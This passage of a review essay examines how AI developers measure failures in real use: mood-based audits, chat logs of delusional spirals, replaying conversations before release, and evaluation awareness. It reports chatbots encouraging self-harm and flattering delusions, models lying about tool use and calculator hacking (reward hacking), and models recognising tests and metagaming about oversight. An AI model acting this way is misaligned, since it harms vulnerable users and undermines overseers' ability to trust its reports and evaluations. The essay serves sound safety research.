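OpenAI did not publish the share of replies in real use that were unsatisfactory. It estimated only that an update to GPT-5 had reduced that share by 65% for conversations about psychosis or mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. On difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model gave satisfactory replies 91% of the time. But OpenAI had chosen those conversations because models tend to fail on them, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

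OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as it refined its definitions, and that later figures might not be comparable. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to track progress with them. If the figure for psychosis fell to 0.04% next year, fewer users might be in trouble, or OpenAI might have narrowed the category.

Even experts disagree about which replies are unsatisfactory. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. As in the Singapore test, the failure rate therefore depends partly on who judges the replies.

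### Using worsening moods to find unknown failures

Both surveys counted things that researchers had already defined. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for failures that nobody has defined yet. A model searches past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse, then assesses whether ChatGPT did anything to cause it. OpenAI groups the resulting diagnoses by theme. It uses only conversations from users whose settings allow their data to improve its models.

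The failures it found varied. One user felt an earthquake and asked where it was centred. ChatGPT described a different earthquake, and when the user objected, it insisted there had been no recent one in the area. Another user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro and got one that deleted whole rows of data. In a third conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to finish work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

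In one mild example of a low-signal failure, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue instead of doing the next step, though any one of those questions would have looked polite on its own.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. A worsening mood is therefore useful but weak evidence of a violation. If moods worsened in 10% of conversations, for example, those conversations would make up only about 18% of the ones with violations. In the other 82%, the user's mood would have stayed the same or improved.

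The true ratio may also be lower than two. When a user complains that a macro has deleted all the data, the judge learns from the complaint both that the user's mood has worsened and what went wrong. The judge might miss the same fault if the conversation ended before the user ran the macro. Judges would then find a larger share of the violations that upset people than of those that didn't, and the link between mood and violations would look stronger than it is. Users can also become upset for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

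Sheahan reports two checks on the judges. In the first, the judges detected well-known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5's cooler tone, without being told which faults to look for. In the second, OpenAI tested them on a mixture of real conversations and red-teaming examples labelled by experts. As a judge, GPT-5 did better than the older reasoning models o3 and o1 at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating their severity. Problems were more common in this test than in ordinary use, so the results do not show what share of the judges' flags would be correct in real traffic.

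The method's main weakness is that people can enjoy a conversation that harms them. Sheahan says the judges sometimes noticed failures that users seemed unable to perceive, but only in conversations that had already turned negative. The search would miss a man who is delighted that ChatGPT finally believes him about his neighbours. Sharma and colleagues' finding about thumbs-up ratings suggests that such cases are common among the most worrying conversations. A developer could partly fill this gap by also examining conversations where the user becomes unusually enthusiastic.

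### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected chat logs from 19 people who had already come to harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say that AI has harmed them emotionally. One of the 19 had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

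The researchers read samples of the logs and defined 28 kinds of message to look for. Gemini 3 Flash then labelled every message, using the three messages before it as context. Signs of delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. More than a third of the chatbots' messages described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance.

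The labels are only moderately reliable. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters with a kappa of 0.57, close to the raters' 0.61 among themselves. Agreement was far worse for some kinds of message, with a kappa of just 0.08 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

For the most serious subjects, two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm (85% precision) and 82 of 133 as expressing violent thoughts (62% precision). Gemini's recall is unknown because the researchers did not search the unflagged messages in the same way.

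After the suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10% (roughly seven cases). The paper gives two different figures, 33% and 17%, for how often the chatbots encouraged violence after the violent messages. The 17% may be a slip, because the paper also gives 16.7% for how often they discouraged violence.

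Moore and colleagues found that after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. They acknowledge that their study shows only correlations. Chatbots' expressions of affection may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to turn it romantic.

Unlike the companies' surveys, this study allowed researchers to read the text, follow one person through many conversations, and in some cases compare the logs with journalists' reports of what had happened. It is therefore much better evidence about how a spiral develops than a one-week sample of separate conversations.

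But the study cannot show how common spirals are. The participants volunteered, several had already appeared in the press, and the researchers excluded logs that did not seem to show delusions, so delusional content would be expected throughout the sample. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. Some of the behaviour might be almost as common in those users' logs, especially since the researchers' definition of sycophancy includes restating what the user has said, which many assistants do routinely.

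### What outsiders can check

Moore and colleagues had to find volunteers because companies keep most of their data private. Moore's team wants companies to give independent researchers and health authorities anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases that might reveal early warning signs. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales, so another company could run the same survey on its own traffic. Outsiders still cannot check the labels on the original conversations.

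Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a first step towards outside access. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the studies and gave the teams only the totals and cluster descriptions. Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work for accuracy and for privacy, misuse and confidentiality risks, but could not block unwelcome findings. The teams studied collaboration, users' feelings and programmers' productivity, so they did not test the disempowerment figures.

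The pilot also showed that such studies can easily go wrong. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had made the descriptions misleading. Anthropic admits such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

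Privacy is the reason for these restrictions, and researchers disagree about how well the current protections work. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and the team identified none. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations, and found that protections like Clio's can fail. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk to the researchers and said it was exploring further protections, but considers such an attack impractical against its real system. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than currently seems practical.

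Stronger privacy protection can also make rare failures harder to see. In the running example, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 12 failures. If the system discarded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, they would disappear or end up in a cluster about something else. Even a million conversations would contain only about 50 failures, and the system would have to put nearly all of them in the same cluster to reach the minimum. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum cluster size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts, but outside researchers cannot do this.

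Counting conversations in fixed categories can measure rarer events, though not very precisely. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% of US conversations contained requests that broke its election rules. Even if the whole sample came from the United States, that would be about five conversations. The 95% interval would then run from about 0.0006% to 0.005%, a roughly sevenfold range, before allowing for labelling errors.

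## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Before releasing a new model, a developer can see how it replies in conversations that people had with an older one. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the method predicts what happens after release.

### How the replay works

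Suppose a user asked ChatGPT for a curry recipe, then for a cheaper version, then whether the dish was safe for someone with a nut allergy. The software keeps everything up to the third question, deletes the rest, and has the new model answer instead. The full method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keep each conversation up to that message. Software removes identifying details.
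2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the judge's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

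Fixing the instructions in advance stops the researchers from adjusting their definitions until the forecast looks right. But since the same judge labels both sets of replies, the comparison only tests whether a replay predicts what that judge will flag. If the judge never recognises a low-signal failure, the forecast and the observed rate will both be zero, even if the failure occurs.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations that ChatGPT users had with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The users had all allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The judge looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use.

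Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before release. They then improved their software and registered a second set on 20 April, after release but before looking at the results. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI already had a test made of difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the difficult prompts predicted it in seven (54%).

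Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, which the researchers counted as a miss. Without extremism, the replays score nine out of ten and the difficult prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the replays were right eight times and the difficult prompts nine, so the advantage of replaying comes from a few large changes. The extremism result still shows a weakness in the difficult prompts, which could not detect a rise from 0.8 to 4.6 extremist replies per 100,000.

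### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Across the three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast would correlate well, though, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the rates from GPT-5.2.

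The replays did better than this "no change" forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test found no evidence of an overall advantage (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the largest successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
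| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. They also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but fabrications became more common.

Williams and colleagues point out that the replays did better than a "no change" forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. This comparison favours the replays, because a "no change" forecast is bound to do badly in categories chosen for having changed. A developer does not know in advance which categories those will be. However, a "no change" forecast can never predict a rise, and warning of rises is the main reason to forecast before release.

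The GPT-5.4 forecast was also too low in all five categories where it was off by more than a factor of two, and underestimates are the more dangerous error. No forecast was more than 1.5 times too high.

The replays beat rate estimates based on the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the results, so they do not count this as confirmation. The forecasts registered before release did not significantly beat either competing method.

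### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. For example, it might enter "38 × 47" and present the answer as a search result. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training without doing what the rewards were meant to encourage.

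Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found it when they ran their audit on replays with that model, so the audit would have revealed the problem before release. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew about the behaviour, and it was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. The result is weak evidence of how well the audit finds rarer or subtler problems.

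For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted that the rate would fall sharply to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The observed rate instead more than tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

There were two possible reasons. The conversations with GPT-5.4 might have differed from the older ones used in the replays, or the replay software might not have reproduced the conditions in ChatGPT. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations.

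| Comparison | What stays the same | What causes any difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | The model and the conversations | The replay environment |
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 replaying its own | The model and the replay environment | The conversations |

The choice of conversations never changed a category's rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the replay environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was generating the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this, which is easier for a developer than predicting what users will ask.

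OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, for disallowed content, the replay environment now causes a median error of only 1.2 times. This median does not rule out errors as extreme as the one for calculator hacking. OpenAI also now makes forecasts by comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that any bias affecting both equally cancels out.

OpenAI used this method to predict that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the replay software had since changed too much.

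### Can models tell a test from real use?

Using real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. The tests contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions and requests to create a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabelled mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

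This shows that the tests are easy to recognise when someone asks, but not that the model recognised them while it was replying. So the researchers also looked for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. In alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

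They also counted "metagaming", which OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* as reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment-test samples and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

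None of these figures measures how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and the evidence on that is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that awareness of being tested affected how often OpenAI's o3 misbehaved, but metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. A model can correctly guess that it is being tested and still be wrong about which answer the test rewards.

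*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews other experiments. In one, researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test, which changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing statements of evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning had at most a small effect on its answers.

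*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more often and got higher safety scores. Awareness may not be the cause, because a blatantly dangerous request both looks like a test and is easy to refuse.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up being tested unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer that counted only unprompted mentions might have concluded that awareness was declining.

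Examining a model's internal activity does not yet solve this problem. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that the internal activity of six freely available models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. But this activity predicted very poorly which replies would mention a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's replies did not mention one. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test. None of the existing methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity.

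Because replays resemble real use, a model that behaves better when it recognises a test has little opportunity to do so in a replay. This resemblance doesn't show how much test awareness has improved scores on traditional tests. To measure that, a tester would have to give a model the same requests many times, with and without clues that it is being tested, and compare the failure rates.

### Simulating an agent's tools

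Agent tasks are harder to replay because the agent reads files, runs programs and contacts other systems. Those systems may have changed since the original task, and letting an unreleased model act on live ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the response to each action.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks. The simulating model had the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then tried to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It mistook the simulation for the real record 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce, when the simulating model had all of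 it.

A simulation can look real and still give the wrong failure rate, for example if it leaves out the unusual error message that makes an agent misbehave. A better check is to replay a model on its own past tasks and compare its rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4, the rates were similar. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used replay to estimate that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly all the misbehaviour was low-severity.

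### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors can't access OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

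*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that the WildChat replays also showed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. The old conversations could not have contained this behaviour, so replaying them can reveal failures specific to a new model.

Some errors were much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll needed a margin of a factor of about 11 in either direction to cover 95% of the WildChat forecasts. The errors were worst for misbehaviour related to tools and longer tasks, which is unsurprising because about two thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were just a single greeting.

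Auditors also lack the models' private reasoning, which can show that a model had identified its answer as false. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect may be larger for some categories, as Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

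WildChat is useful to auditors mainly because they can give the same conversations to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

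An auditor still needs access to a model before its release. The 2.44 figure also may not apply to other companies' models, because OpenAI calculated it from its own private data and WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models. Other companies would have to check WildChat forecasts against their own traffic.

### What one new reply can show

Each replay ends after one new reply. Suppose the current model has been gently disagreeing with a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him, and the new model is more agreeable. The new model's reply may seem only a little too sympathetic, but the replay can't show what the man would believe after 30 more like it.

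Replaying tests how the new model handles a conversation that is already long. For an agent, a single turn can include hundreds of actions, so a replay can also capture harm that builds up during a task.

Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. This is weak evidence about harm that builds up gradually, because a single reply can break the rules in most of their categories and the judge labelled only the last reply. The overall rates might also hardly change if a small share of conversations became much worse over time.

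Their replays of GPT-5.4's own conversations are more informative. In those conversations, users had been responding to GPT-5.4's earlier replies, while in the older ones they had been responding to GPT-5.2's. The choice of conversations never changed a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the new model's influence on earlier turns probably had a limited effect on these averages. But this comparison can't reveal harm that the judge fails to recognise in the last reply.

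The alternative is to simulate the user as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated customers having whole conversations with agents that handled card requests at the bank Nubank. Scores from the simulations correlated strongly with scores from real conversations across four versions of one agent. But four versions are very few for a correlation, and the scores measured service quality, not rare harms. A developer could combine the two methods by starting from a real conversation and having a simulated user continue it.

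### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says its replays cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The failure in the running example occurs in 1 of every 20,000 conversations, but each replay tests only one reply. If every conversation has ten replies and a failing one contains a single bad reply, the rate is 1 in 200,000 replies, right at OpenAI's limit.

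The search for new kinds of failure has a similar limit. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate that any new kind must occur in fewer than about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times. Calculator hacking is the only example they give of such an audit finding a new kind. Even if the assumption is correct, a service that produces 10 million replies a day could have nearly 290 failures a day of a kind nobody has noticed.

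A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, and a developer could also apply tail forecasting to the replays. Neither would help much if a new model has abilities that earlier models lacked, because the old conversations would not include the requests people make once they discover those abilities.
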